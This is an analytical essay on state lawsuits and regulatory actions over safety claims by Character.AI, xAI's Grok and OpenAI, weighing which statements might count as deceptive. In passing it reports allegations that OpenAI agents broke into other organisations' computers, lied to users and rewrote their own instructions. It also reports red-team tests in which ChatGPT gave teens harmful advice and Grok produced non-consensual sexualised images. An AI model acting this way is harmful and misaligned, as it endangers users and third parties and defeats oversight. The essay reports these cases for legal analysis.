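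Biedscheid's order already covers chatbots. It requires Meta to prevent New Mexico's minors from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its AI characters and assistants. He imposed this requirement without the free-speech reservations he had about algorithms. He noted that Meta had described at length how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He thought such misuse could reasonably be expected. A developer would therefore struggle to defend a claim of safety by saying it had assumed people would follow the instructions.

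Other parts of the case are harder to apply to chatbots. Much of the evidence about Meta concerned algorithms that introduced adults to children, which a chatbot talking with one person does not do. New Mexico also had an expert estimate, disputed by Meta's witnesses, that one in ten residents aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. A state would need comparable evidence about chatbots to win a similar nuisance fund.

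Addiction may also be a weaker theme against OpenAI than against Meta. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. But an average can hide a small group of very heavy users. In Meta's data, the top 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spent at least 290 minutes a day on the platform.

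AI developers also publish more about their products' failures than Meta did, mainly in system cards, which should narrow the gap between what their staff know and what the public can find out. But few parents read system cards, and a warning in one may not correct a reassuring safety page any more than Meta's enforcement reports did. To show that the two differ in substance, the states will also want OpenAI's internal records, and New Mexico's case took more than two years to reach a jury after the complaint.

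## Safety features announced after harm: Character.AI and Grok

Two AI companies have announced safeguards after people accused their products of serious harm, much as Meta improved its protections for teenagers while New Mexico was suing it. Regulators still pursued both AI companies. Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot app Character.AI, announced four rounds of protections for minors between October 2024 and October 2025, as families sued over suicides and self-harm. In January 2026, Elon Musk's xAI announced several restrictions on its chatbot Grok, which people were using to make sexualised images of women and children.

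### Character.AI's four announcements

Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, lets users talk to AI characters based on celebrities, cartoon figures or other users' inventions. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a court filing by state attorneys general, reports more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025. Users who had given their age as under 18 held more than 2.1 million of them.

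The table sets the company's main announcements beside the events around them, as Kentucky's complaint of January 2026 describes them.

| Announcement | Main changes | Earlier events | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline, a more restricted model for minors, a reminder after an hour's use | Megan Garcia sued the same day over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | In November a reporter using the account of a declared 16-year-old found a character encouraging extreme dieting |
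| 12 December 2024 | Minors limited to characters that staff had reviewed, more prominent disclaimers | Two parents had sued in Texas three days earlier | Users and a reporter complained to the company between January and June 2025 |
| 25 March 2025 | "Parental Insights", a weekly report to parents | The first families' lawsuits | Within three days a reporter found that a teenager could stop the reports by changing an email address |
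| 29 October 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, new age checks | Texas's attorney general had opened an inquiry in August, and three more families had sued in September | In December the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that researchers had got in with a false age |

The FTC had also ordered several chatbot makers to supply information in 2025. But the dates do not prove that lawsuits caused the changes. Character.AI almost certainly took more than a day to build its October 2024 tools, so the timing is better evidence of why it publicised them than of why it built them.

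Some of the later reports are also weaker evidence than they appear. According to Kentucky, *60 Minutes* investigated after the company announced its changes, but the researchers may have logged in before the ban on open-ended chat took effect. The state redacted most details of the 2025 complaints because it drew on documents the company had marked confidential. Readers of the public version can see that people complained, but not whether a new control had failed or had never applied to them.

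### Which statements Kentucky calls deceptive

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* calls this the first state lawsuit against Character.AI. It also reports that the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled other lawsuits that month.

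Coleman alleges that the company presented Character.AI as safe, age-appropriate and responsibly moderated while knowing of many harmful conversations with minors. Some of the statements Coleman cites would support a deception claim much better than others. The website's assurance that the company took "safety seriously" is probably puffery. Chief executive Karandeep Anand's remark about the need to "keep building the safest AI platform on the planet" is probably puffery too, although "keep" implies that the platform was already the safest.

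Shazeer predicted on a podcast in January 2023 that the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". This is a claim about health, and regulators expect evidence for such claims even when a listener might discount them as a founder's enthusiasm.

The best candidate for a misleading claim is probably Character.AI's online Safety Center in early 2024. There the company wrote that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others", and listed content it would not allow, including pornography and material that glorifies self-harm. A parent could reasonably read the page as describing what a child would see in the app, much as regulators read NGL's marketing as a claim that its filters worked. The company could argue that "should" expresses a goal and that the list was a set of rules for users. Kentucky would also have to show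 that the filters failed often enough to make the description misleading, and much of its evidence on this is under seal.

Its criticism of the announcements themselves is harder to fit into deception law. Coleman says the October 2024 measures were neither industry standard nor sufficient, but a company can truthfully announce a weak tool. Parental Insights showed parents how long their child spent on the app each day and with which characters, but not what they discussed. The company modestly described it as a "first step". However, the headline promised "Enhanced Safety for Teens", and the announcement did not mention that teenagers could switch off the reports by changing an email address, which a parent would not expect. That omission gives the state a better argument than the tool's limited scope does.

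Coleman also alleges that the company never disclosed to people in Kentucky risks including that its chatbots would encourage self-harm and that its parental controls were largely ineffective. Such omissions could make the company's reassuring statements about moderation half-truths.

The company has defended itself publicly in general terms, telling *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". Coleman added that sentence to the complaint as another deceptive statement. The word "always" was unwise because it includes the product's 2022 launch. Kentucky alleges that the founders released the product before finishing safety work they had endorsed that February in a research paper on LaMDA, a chatbot model they had earlier helped to build at Google.

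Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* treats the suit as a model for other states. Kentucky wants an injunction, the company's gains from the alleged conduct and up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. Because the penalty depends on wilfulness, the company's state of mind matters. The dated announcements could help either side, since they show both that the company knew there was a problem and that it was trying to fix it.

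### Disclaimers and characters who claim to be doctors

Character.AI reminds users in every chat that the character is not a real person. The company revised the notice in October 2024 and promised a more prominent one that December. Kentucky argues that characters can undermine the notice by claiming to be real. It cites Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, which warned in April 2025 that such claims could confuse users about what is real.

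A notice in every chat is much harder to miss than fine print, but the character's replies come after it and are far more numerous and more personal in tone. The American Psychological Association, in an advisory that Kentucky quotes, warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a chatbot tells them. A court that considered how a reasonable 14-year-old would read the notice might therefore give it less weight than an adult would expect.

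The state's evidence of actual confusion is less helpful because it predates the current notice. Kentucky reproduces App Store reviews from August 2024, two months before the first revision. It also quotes the company as promising in its marketing that "Characters are good at pretending to be real", but the sentence comes from a help page for users who suspected that a person was typing the replies. That context helps both sides, since the company was correcting a mistake but evidently knew it was common.

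In December 2024, Character.AI decided not to ban characters called "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor", but to strengthen the warning against relying on them for professional advice. In August 2025, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots, were deceptively marketing themselves as mental-health tools. TechCrunch's *Texas attorney general accuses Meta, Character.AI of misleading kids* quotes Paxton's concern that vulnerable users, especially children, would believe they were getting legitimate mental-health care.

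This is mainly a theory of implied claims, under which a company need not advertise therapy if people infer it from a character's name and sympathetic manner. The company could reply that users create and name many of the characters, so Texas would have to show that the company itself conveyed the claim, for instance by recommending such characters to people in distress. According to Bot Mutiny, the states said in an October 2026 filing that Kentucky's attorney general was the only one to have sued, so the Texas inquiry had apparently not led to a lawsuit by then.

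In May 2026, Pennsylvania asked a state court to stop a character that was allegedly presenting itself as a licensed doctor, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports. Because the charge is practising medicine without a licence, the state does not have to show that a reasonable user took the character for a doctor. A disclaimer may therefore be less useful as a defence.

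### Whether the protections would survive a sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later the attorneys general of 39 states, not including Texas, and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to deal with the company's safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny reports that they had been negotiating with the company but had not reached an agreement before it filed.

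The states objected that Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors covered only users the company had correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it, and that it left out Stories, a feature in which users set up scenes between characters. They also feared that a buyer could drop the ban. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises the objection as a concern that the measures are "not compulsory". Kentucky had already called them "late, vague, and voluntary" in January.

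The states wanted a buyer to accept binding conditions, including:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user enters
- limits on open-ended chats with minors
- removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

The third condition goes well beyond the stronger disclaimers the company chose in 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page draft contract for bidders included none of the states' nine conditions, although the court could still add terms when approving a sale. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, reports that Oregon also objected that a buyer would not have to honour users' requests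 to delete their data.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the new owner as committed to "the high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld". This further safety statement came while Kentucky was disputing in court that the company had upheld such standards.

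The company also promised not to transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to the buyer. This promise is more specific but, like the ban on chat, it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. The states argue that the app lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, so it probably recorded many minors as adults. If the company removes only the accounts it has labelled as under 18, those minors' conversations will go to the buyer with everyone else's. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

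Bankruptcy normally lets a state continue a consumer-protection suit but not collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. If Kentucky's share of the 2.1 million declared minors' accounts matches its 1.3% share of the US population, it has about 28,000 of them. At one wilful violation per account, penalties would total about $56 million, slightly more than the two winning bids combined. This estimate is rough, since one child can have several accounts and a court might count violations differently, but it suggests that an injunction may be worth more to Kentucky than the penalties. The state has asked for one that would also bind the company's successors, and its suit names the founders personally.

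The company may also benefit from having promised less about privacy. Bot Mutiny notes that the safeguard the states cited, a court-appointed privacy ombudsman, applies only if a company told users it would not transfer their data. Character.AI told its users the opposite in its policy.

### Grok's restrictions in January 2026

People can use Grok as a separate chatbot or address it publicly through its account on the social network X. In early January, people used the public account to undress women, and some children, in photographs. Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that they did this thousands of times an hour at the peak. Governments around the world were protesting by 6 January, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026).

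X first addressed its users' behaviour, warning through its Safety account at the start of January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The warning included no promise to change Grok itself. xAI described an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards (Malwarebytes, *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes*, 2026). "Isolated" is hard to reconcile with thousands of requests an hour, though xAI may have meant only the images of minors.

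X then limited image editing to verified, paying users. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool and probably made them easier to trace, but it did not protect women whose photographs subscribers chose to edit. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that the technology publication MediaNama found that Grok's account was still undressing women in images and that the limits were applied inconsistently even among paying users. Later in January, X announced curbs on the images Grok could produce in public posts.

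### What the reporters' tests found

Nine Reuters reporters then asked Grok for sexualised images of people, telling it that the subjects had not consented. In some prompts they added that the subjects were vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them. Reuters described the tests in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February 2026.

| Round | Prompts | Prompts that produced sexualised images | Share |
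|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second | 43 | 29 | 67% |
| Both | 98 | 74 | 76% |

The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. With so few prompts, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. The reporters also chose their prompts to test the limits, so the figures do not measure the share of ordinary requests that Grok fulfilled. But they clearly refute a claim that Grok no longer made such images.

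X's announcement was narrower than that. The reporters found that Grok's public account no longer produced the images in such numbers, but the chatbot still made them on request. X could therefore say that it had done what it announced. The announcement would still have been misleading if reasonable readers did not understand that the curbs covered only public posts. Someone worried about a stranger altering their photograph would care about the chatbot too, since a user can make an image privately and post it elsewhere.

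xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies". It would have had trouble arguing that no company could block such requests, because systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable ones. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cautions that people can also use competing image generators for this purpose. Refusing the reporters' direct requests is easier than resisting a user who keeps rewording them, so the comparison shows that Grok's safeguards were unusually weak, without showing that anyone else's were reliable.

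### How regulators responded to Grok

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January under the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. When X announced its curbs, Ofcom welcomed them but kept investigating what had gone wrong. It was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in mid-October (Ofcom, 2026). *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom also had serious concerns at that time about X's handling of illegal hate and terrorist material, despite faster moderation.

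The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X later in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. One issue was whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before releasing them in Europe. Even if the filter X added afterwards works well, it does not show that X had done so. The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its annual revenue.

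California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI in mid-January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter the same week. A bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Illinois's, also demanded that xAI stop Grok from generating such images.

None of these regulators needed to show that X or xAI had deceived anyone. That suits the facts, because deception law protects people who rely on a company's statements when they choose or use its product, and many of the people Grok depicted undressed had never used it. Their complaint is about the images. Some X users, however, may have kept posting photographs because they believed the new restrictions worked. A deception case on their behalf would be plausible but would leave out much of the harm.

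### What a late safeguard changes

A court would judge what Character.AI's Safety Center told parents in early 2024 against the app as it was then. The app had been open to the public for 25 months when the company announced its suicide-prevention pop-up, and for more than three years when it announced the ban on open-ended chat for minors. A safeguard that works still reduces future harm, and may persuade a court that a narrower order is enough.

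One argument for giving late safeguards more credit is that a company may fix problems quietly, or leave them alone, if each new tool gives plaintiffs another statement to attack. American courts recognise part of this concern and generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective. But this rule does not protect a company from a new deception claim if it exaggerates the repair in public. OpenAI's parental controls, also introduced after a family had sued, raise the same issue.

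Both companies could have lowered this risk by stating what their safety tools covered. Character.AI could have told parents that its limits applied only to users it had identified as under 18, and that a child who gave a false birthdate might avoid them. X could have said that its restrictions applied to Grok's public posts and that the separate chatbot might still produce the images. These statements would have been embarrassing, but they would have told parents and X users which precautions they still needed to take.

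## The state lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety claims to families

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and began the complaint by disputing OpenAI's web page about those controls. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. No court has yet decided whether any of the statements in these cases were deceptive.

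Much of Florida's 83-page complaint is about what ChatGPT allegedly did to people, such as encouraging suicides, helping with killings and weakening students' thinking. Those allegations could be true even if OpenAI had never published anything about safety. The allegations about what OpenAI told families are narrower.

### The statements Florida attacks

According to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the state's complaint opens with a screenshot of the parental-controls page and its phrase "Built with safety in mind", to which Florida responds, "Not so." The complaint then quotes a second safety page, LinkedIn posts and several advertisements.

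| Statement | Where OpenAI made it | What Florida sets against it | Can a court check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Parental-controls page | Optional account linking, no age verification, hurried testing | Hardly, because it describes an intention |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Page titled "How we think about safety and alignment" | Disbanded safety teams, staff who said products came first | Hardly, unless OpenAI did not believe it |
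| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | LinkedIn post | Tests by researchers posing as teenagers, deaths of young users | Partly, because of "by default" |
| People can use ChatGPT to manage their health | Social media posts | A study of amateur diagnosis, a teenager's death after drug advice | Yes, if the posts imply reliable advice |
| ChatGPT can help run a farm or a family business | Advertising campaigns | Invented court cases, wrong tax advice, errors about news | The complaint is about an omission |
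| ChatGPT's agent "surpasses human performance" on data tasks | OpenAI's blog, July 2025 | No contrary result on those tasks | Yes |
| A "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman, promoting GPT-5 | The same errors as for the advertising | Probably not, as puffery |

Florida has opened with "with safety in mind," one of the hardest phrases to prove false, because a company can build a product with safety in mind and still build it badly. On a page about parental controls, the phrase might also describe only the controls.

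Some of Florida's evidence against it concerns GPT-4o, the model that Raine and several others in the complaint used. Florida alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved the launch to the day before Google released a rival model and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A jury that believed all this might conclude that OpenAI did not honestly mean the phrase. But this evidence is about one model, and Florida's lawyers saved the page two years later, when OpenAI had released several newer models.

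The state's argument is stronger if it reads the phrase in the context of the whole page. Under Florida's consumer-protection statute, courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so a court there is likely to consider the page's overall impression. A parent who reads about protective tools under a reassuring slogan may assume that OpenAI knows which users are children and warns their parents of trouble. Florida disputes both assumptions, alleging that the free version does not verify anyone's age, that a child's account need not be linked to a parent's, and that even parents with linked accounts receive alerts only in "limited situations".

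A court can check all of that. It would also want to know how clearly the page explained the limits. Florida puts "limited situations" in quotation marks, which suggests that the words are OpenAI's and that the company had disclosed at least one limit somewhere.

The sentence about OpenAI's mission is close to textbook puffery. Florida tries to show that the company did not believe it, and quotes Jan Leike, who led a team working on controlling very advanced AI, as telling the board that safety came third, behind products and capabilities research. Leike's message is good evidence of one senior researcher's opinion, but OpenAI could reply that a company can argue internally about priorities and still regard safety as central.

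Later in its complaint, Florida cites a more specific promise, OpenAI's pledge to give Leike's team 20% of its computing power. Relying on an article in the *New Yorker*, Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, mostly on old chips. The comparison is complicated because OpenAI's public pledge, made in July 2023, was for 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Florida's deception count does not list the pledge, although a promise with a number in it is much easier to test than "core to our mission".

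### "Safe by default"

The LinkedIn post to families is stronger evidence for Florida. "By default" means that protection applies without parents doing anything. This is evidently untrue of the alerts, which require a parent to link accounts, but it may be true of other protections, such as limits on what ChatGPT will discuss with a teenager. The word "helps" is the most useful to OpenAI's defense, because a safeguard can help even if it works half the time.

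Default protection also depends on recognising which users are teenagers. If a million teenagers used ChatGPT and OpenAI correctly identified 90% of them, the other 100,000 would get the adult version, and their parents couldn't tell that from the post. OpenAI says it puts users into the protective version when it is unsure of their age, which should reduce that number but doesn't help teenagers whom the system classifies as adults with high confidence.

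Florida's most relevant evidence on teenagers comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as teenagers and talked to ChatGPT. It typically gave them a brief warning, then detailed, personalised advice on drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. It also wrote suicide notes for a fictitious 13-year-old girl.

Other studies in the complaint may support a warning about chatbots in general, but they are weak proof that a particular sentence about ChatGPT was false. A psychiatrist's figures on dangerous advice to distressed adolescents cover several chatbots together. Drexel University researchers found signs of addiction in teenagers' own posts about companion chatbots, but ChatGPT is not a typical companion chatbot. Florida also quotes a chatbot that encouraged a girl who was hearing voices to go into the woods, but the source is an article about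 AI companions and the complaint does not identify the chatbot as ChatGPT.

Raine died in April 2025 and the campaign group published its tests that August, both before OpenAI introduced parental controls. If OpenAI wrote the LinkedIn post after introducing them, Florida will need evidence of how the later version responded to teenagers. Internal records, such as OpenAI's own tests of how often the protections fail, would be more persuasive than Raine's case or the group's tests.

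### Reliability and what the advertisements left out

Besides its claims about children, Florida objects that two OpenAI advertising campaigns did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes or invents information. One showed ChatGPT helping a family run a 2,000-acre farm, including mapping where to plant and diagnosing crop problems. The other showed it helping a tamale business with pricing, staffing and mechanical faults.

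OpenAI could argue that viewers understand a tool can help with a farm without always being right. ChatGPT also displays a reminder that it can make mistakes, but people see it only after they start using the product, so it should matter more for a daily user than for someone deciding whether to subscribe.

Florida cites an international study by broadcasters as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. The study found that about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. That figure covers several chatbots, and answering questions about news is very different from making crop maps. Using it this way resembles the mistake the FTC attributed to Workado. Florida's examples of lawyers who filed invented cases do involve ChatGPT, but they don't show how often this happens.

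The health posts are probably the best target in the advertising, because regulators presume that health claims are material and expect good evidence for them. Florida cites a study in which laypeople using AI misdiagnosed conditions as often as people working on their own. Two users described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the AI told only one of them to seek emergency care. If OpenAI's posts encouraged people to rely on ChatGPT for such decisions, the company should have had its own evidence that the advice was dependable.

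Florida also argues that ChatGPT's manner is a misrepresentation because it writes "I" and uses emotional language. The complaint mentions an experiment in which people chatted with both a human and GPT-4.5, and more often identified GPT-4.5 as the human. But those participants did not know which was which, while people who open ChatGPT know it is an AI. The argument is stronger for young children and people in a delusional state, but Florida would need to persuade a court to judge ChatGPT's manner from their perspective.

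### Which counts depend on deception

The complaint has ten counts, and only two of them are mainly about false or misleading statements.

| Count | Legal ground | What Florida mainly has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| III | Deceptive practices under state law | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | A false statement on which people relied, and resulting harm |
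| I and II | Unfair and unconscionable practices | Substantial injury that people could not avoid, or grossly one-sided terms they had no real choice about |
| IV | Unfair collection of children's data | Collection from under-13s without the parental notice and consent that federal rules require |
| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | A lack of care that caused harm |
| VII and VIII | Product liability | A defective design or a missing warning that caused harm |
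| X | Public nuisance | Unreasonable conduct that harmed the community |

Florida's fraud claim (count IX) is harder to prove than its deception claim under the consumer statute (count III). Count III does not require the state to show that a parent read the LinkedIn post and believed it. For the fraud claim, Florida alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances but describes no particular person who did. It also alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, although fraud normally requires actual knowledge. The lower standard is enough for civil penalties under the consumer statute, which treats a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

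The killings described in the complaint fit negligence and nuisance claims better than deception claims. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 after asking ChatGPT about guns, publicity and the busiest times at the student union. His victims had not relied on anything OpenAI said about safety. A finding that OpenAI should have prevented those conversations would provide little evidence about whether its advertising misled parents.

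The deception count overlaps somewhat with other counts. Under the design-defect count, a court can ask whether ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a developer's reassurances help form that expectation. Florida's unconscionability count also rests partly on the allegation that OpenAI misled people about safety. So a jury that rejected the deception count might still treat the phrase "safe by default" as evidence on other counts.

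### The claim against Sam Altman

Florida names Altman in every count except fraud. Merely running a company does not usually make an executive liable for its deceptive practices, so Florida alleges that Altman took part in them by choosing which features went into ChatGPT and overruling staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If a court accepted this, Altman could personally owe penalties.

Florida devotes many pages to accounts by former colleagues and board members who called Altman deceptive, going back to a location-sharing company he ran before OpenAI. It also describes the board's decision to fire him in November 2023 for lack of candour, and his return within days. Courts generally do not let a party prove that someone acted dishonestly on one occasion by showing that they had been dishonest on others. Altman's alleged statements to the board about safety reviews are more relevant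 because they concern what he knew, but their audience was the board, not the public.

The main public product claim that Florida attributes to Altman personally is his remark about experts in your pocket, which is among the easiest to defend as puffery. The case against him as a decision-maker therefore looks stronger than the case against him as the speaker. It would be stronger still if internal records showed that he approved the messages to parents while knowing about failures in the protections.

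### Whether a court could stop OpenAI calling ChatGPT safe

Florida is seeking damages (including punitive damages), legal costs and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer statute. It says ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. One violation for each of 20,000 children would bring penalties of up to $200 million, though a court could count violations differently.

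Uthmeier summed up his demands in a video quoted in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026): "Stop calling it safe. Stop pretending it's human. Stop selling it to kids." The privacy group EPIC, in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), also describes the suit as an attempt to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. In the complaint, Florida seeks an order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, but does not ask the court to forbid the word "safe".

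A court can forbid misleading advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect, but an order banning the word "safe" might not survive because it would also cover true statements, such as a report that one version was safer than another. An order that only forbids misrepresentation would add little to existing law and leave OpenAI unsure which statements are allowed. The FTC's orders against Evolv and Workado suggest a more workable form. A court could list subjects, such as age detection, alerts to parents and responses to suicidal users, and require OpenAI to have competent evidence before making claims about them.

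On 28 September Florida went much further and asked for a temporary injunction. Stan reports that it would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations. Florida argued that OpenAI had called for such restraint and had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's view that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology.

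These requests do not fit the deception count well. If OpenAI misled parents about teenage accounts, a court can make it correct the statements without deciding how it should develop its next model. The motion also relies on incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The June complaint does not mention these incidents, so Florida may have to amend it before a court will treat them as grounds for an order. The request that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy is more modest and seems more likely to succeed.

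### What the October suits add

The eight October suits repeat many of Florida's themes, including dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and false sympathy towards vulnerable users. They mainly add allegations about AI agents. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of creating models that hacked into companies, lied to their human users and wrote themselves new instructions. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT had been adequately tested for safety.

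Florida had also made that allegation about testing, but its complaint quotes no statement on the subject and only refers to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The later incidents give the states new evidence that testing was inadequate. The states still need to identify a statement to consumers that this evidence contradicts, and to show why that statement would matter to a family choosing a chatbot.

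Most of the plaintiffs had already raised the subject with OpenAI. In a 3 August letter to Altman, 15 state attorneys general (2026) accused the company of an "inability or unwillingness" to ensure its products' safety. Florida signed, as did all the October plaintiffs except Arizona and West Virginia.

Arizona's suit has more to do with families. Attorney General Kris Mayes presented it as a deception case in her announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Arizona alleges, according to the Associated Press, that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If Arizona can show a pattern, that evidence would undermine OpenAI's assurances to parents more directly than a general study of chatbots would, because parents who trust the alerts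 also expect to hear from their children.

Idaho makes the broadest claim, that OpenAI's conduct has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A court can judge a statement about teenage accounts without deciding whether that is true, and the phrase may distract from allegations that are easier to prove.

The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. Florida's complaint cites a shooting there, at Tumbler Ridge, in which it alleges a user killed nine people after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. A Canadian court would apply its own law, so an American ruling on deception would not bind it.

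### OpenAI's safeguards and its defence

OpenAI has responded publicly that it already protects minors. In a statement quoted by Florida Phoenix, the company said its "industry leading" protections included a more protective version for minors, a tool that predicts a user's age, and ways for parents to monitor their children's use of AI.

Florida alleges that ChatGPT does not verify age, and OpenAI says it predicts age. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because verifying age means checking something like an identity document, while predicting it means estimating from how a person uses the account, which is less intrusive but easier to get wrong. Florida also alleges that people can start talking to ChatGPT without an account, and a system has little to base a prediction on when an anonymous user first starts a chat.

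The word "monitor" may cause OpenAI more trouble, because a parent could reasonably take it to mean seeing what a child discusses with ChatGPT. Florida alleges that parents cannot get that information and that alerts are limited even for linked accounts. OpenAI made the statement in reply to the lawsuit, but it still publicly describes a safety feature, so the states can test its accuracy as they would any other such statement.

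In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual conversations. The Associated Press points out that the allegations in the October suits may all concern earlier events. The states reply that it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media said in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

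Those findings may help the states more than the older studies do, because they concern the current product and what OpenAI has said about it. But a court may order less relief if the protections work.

OpenAI has also said that no system can be perfect, which is true and which a reasonable parent presumably knows. But parents cannot tell from this general admission whether the alerts miss one dangerous conversation in a hundred or one in three.

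Warnings in technical documents can also work against the company. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. Florida quotes this as proof that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI can answer that it disclosed the danger publicly, though few parents read technical reports. It would be unfortunate if companies concluded that such disclosures were a mistake, because a company that hides the same knowledge is in a worse position once a state obtains its internal records.

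Private litigation over the Florida State University shooting shows some of the legal arguments OpenAI is likely to make. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a widow's reply to the company's First Amendment defence. These arguments could help OpenAI against Florida's negligence and product-liability counts, but much less against the deception count.

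### From California's welcome to a 42-state subpoena

In September 2025, California's attorney general welcomed the protections OpenAI was announcing. Nine months later, the same office was helping to lead an investigation of the company. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served a subpoena in that investigation on 12 June on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers advertising, users' health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating and pointed to its new protections for younger users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. California has since sued as well, over OpenAI's statements about internal testing.

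An official can welcome the announcement of a safeguard without having tested it, and the welcome did not certify that the safeguard worked. OpenAI could still cite the welcome as evidence that its measures looked reasonable at the time, which might help it defend against a negligence claim or argue for a smaller penalty.

### Where the cases stand

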